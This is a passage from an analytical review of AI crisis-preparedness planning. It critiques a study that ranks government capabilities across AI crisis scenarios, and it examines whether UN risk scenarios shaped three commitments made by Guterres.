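Two of these terms have different meanings here than in the worked example. A no-regret capability need not help in every scenario, and the worst-case rule is based on the seven most severe scenarios rather than on each capability's lowest score.

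Coordination seems to help a little in most crises, while containing an AI model's deployment seems to end a few of them. International joint action and institutional mobilisation (getting a government's own organisations moving) led the ranking under every rule except decisive-only, the strictest test of effectiveness. Under that rule, institutional mobilisation qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployment rose to 32 per cent, the highest of any capability.

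Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore act before settling its attitude to risk. But the rules agree partly because their criteria overlap. Any case that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule also passes no-regret, and any case that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing. Rules that share so many criteria will tend to produce similar rankings whatever the ratings are. The decisive-only result shows how far the order can move when a rule has an additional requirement.

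The evidence is also thin. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and supplied the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Any of the 52 unrated capabilities might outrank the two leaders. Mengesha and colleagues say that they consider the ranking tentative and that they rated only 13 because they lacked the person-hours to do more.

Ranking policies may be the wrong approach for the worst crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were necessary at the same time, so a government that funded only the top three would have gained almost nothing. The biological scenarios required far fewer at once. Decision rules that score policies one at a time, as in the invented table, don't account for this dependence, so an analyst would have to score whole packages of policies to capture it.

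For a study of cooperation, the most useful feature of this design is that none of the questions defining the scenarios concerns relations between states. Joint action is only one of the policies being tested, so the design avoids the circularity that spoils a treaty's score on the UN's axis. But the scenarios do not vary in whether other governments would agree to help. A high rating for international joint action therefore means that a government would want it in most AI crises, not that it could get it. Adding a fourth question, on whether the major powers were willing to cooperate, would separate wanting joint action from being able to get it, but would double the number of scenarios.

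In applying the gate for improvisation, the team judged that governments could not improvise most of the rated capabilities in time, particularly in crises of lost control or concentrated power. In biological and cyber crises, governments could rely more on existing institutions. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap preparations: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking in advance which companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response. Both would be worth doing even if the ranking were wrong.

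They also warn that a collection of scenarios can distort a plan. The US government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. If each scenario counts equally, a capability useful only against terrorists can score 80 per cent, while one useful in every other kind of emergency cannot score more than 20 per cent. The choice of scenarios therefore gave terrorism four times the weight of everything else, without anyone having to decide that it should. The scenarios date from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their own unweighted collection has the same problem and recommend revisiting it whenever agreed signposts appear.

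Checking a collection of crises against futures written by someone else offers some protection. Mengesha and colleagues compared theirs with the five worlds in the June 2026 edition of the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030, and judged that each crisis could occur in at least two of those worlds.

### The UN's three commitments

The United Nations gives "policy formulation" as one purpose of its scenarios, but its report does not list policies, score them or set out a decision rule. In a short closing chapter after the four futures, Guterres commits to create a task team immediately on risks to the information ecosystem, to finalise procedures by December 2025 for responding to complex global shocks, and to publish a second risk report by December 2026.

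The task team was to study how misinformation and disinformation affect the UN's own work. Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* reports that the UN's Department of Global Communications had already begun to assess this. That is part of the job Guterres described, but an assessment by one department does not establish that he created a team for the whole UN system.

The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* traces the phrase "complex global shocks" to *Our Common Agenda* in 2021. UN member states took up the idea in September 2024 in Action 54 of the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. They asked Guterres only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the response to such shocks, within the UN's existing authorities and in consultation with member states. He later went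 further and promised to finalise standard operating procedures.

The United Nations' tracking page, *Action 54(a)*, marks as complete an internal task team (separate from the one on information risks), due by 30 April 2025, and a short paper on definitions and existing mechanisms, due by 30 June. Consultations with member states were to follow in the last quarter of 2025, the quarter for which Guterres had promised finished procedures. The tracker's front page, the United Nations' *Overview of the UN's progress* (2025), was last updated on 25 September 2025, so the tracker's entries probably describe the position three months before the deadline. Whether the UN finished the procedures on time is unconfirmed.

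*Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a review of the Pact from the same centre, describes slow but steady progress on several of the Pact's major goals, while funding and political support for international organisations were falling fast.

Guterres kept the third promise early when the second report came out in September 2026. He had said that it would track changes in perception and report progress in reducing global risks. The six key findings on the United Nations page for the new edition cover respondents' opinions but not progress in reducing risks. The closest thing in the press coverage is also an opinion. According to allAfrica, 86 per cent of respondents said that funding for risk reduction was insufficient.

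Tracing any of these decisions to the scenarios would require evidence that it came after them, that it relied on something found only in a storyline, and that the UN would otherwise have done something else. None of the three decisions meets all these conditions. The work on shocks began in 2021, and both of the completed steps had deadlines before the scenarios appeared in July 2025. A regular risk report was also proposed in 2021. The information team is the most plausible case, because disinformation leads the Status Quo scenario. But disinformation was already the standout vulnerability in the survey, which is a simpler explanation for both the team and the scenario's emphasis. The team's brief also contains nothing specific to that storyline, such as the danger that governments will cut their networks off from one another.

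On the available evidence, the scenarios helped the United Nations to present an existing programme but not to choose it. The United Nations attributes the commitments to its analysis of "risk importance, preparedness, and vulnerability", all of which came from the survey. The closing chapter mentions the scenarios only to argue that cooperation in general is urgent. They may still have influenced a diplomat or a ministry without leaving a public record, since governments have little reason to announce such influence.

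Even rough scores could have improved that programme. Procedures for complex global shocks would achieve little in Breakdown, where governments would not follow them, or in Breakthrough, where governments and companies already coordinate within hours. They would be most useful in Status Quo and Progress, so the drafters should write them for governments that distrust one another. A response should be able to begin with only some members taking part, and before anyone has agreed on who caused the crisis.
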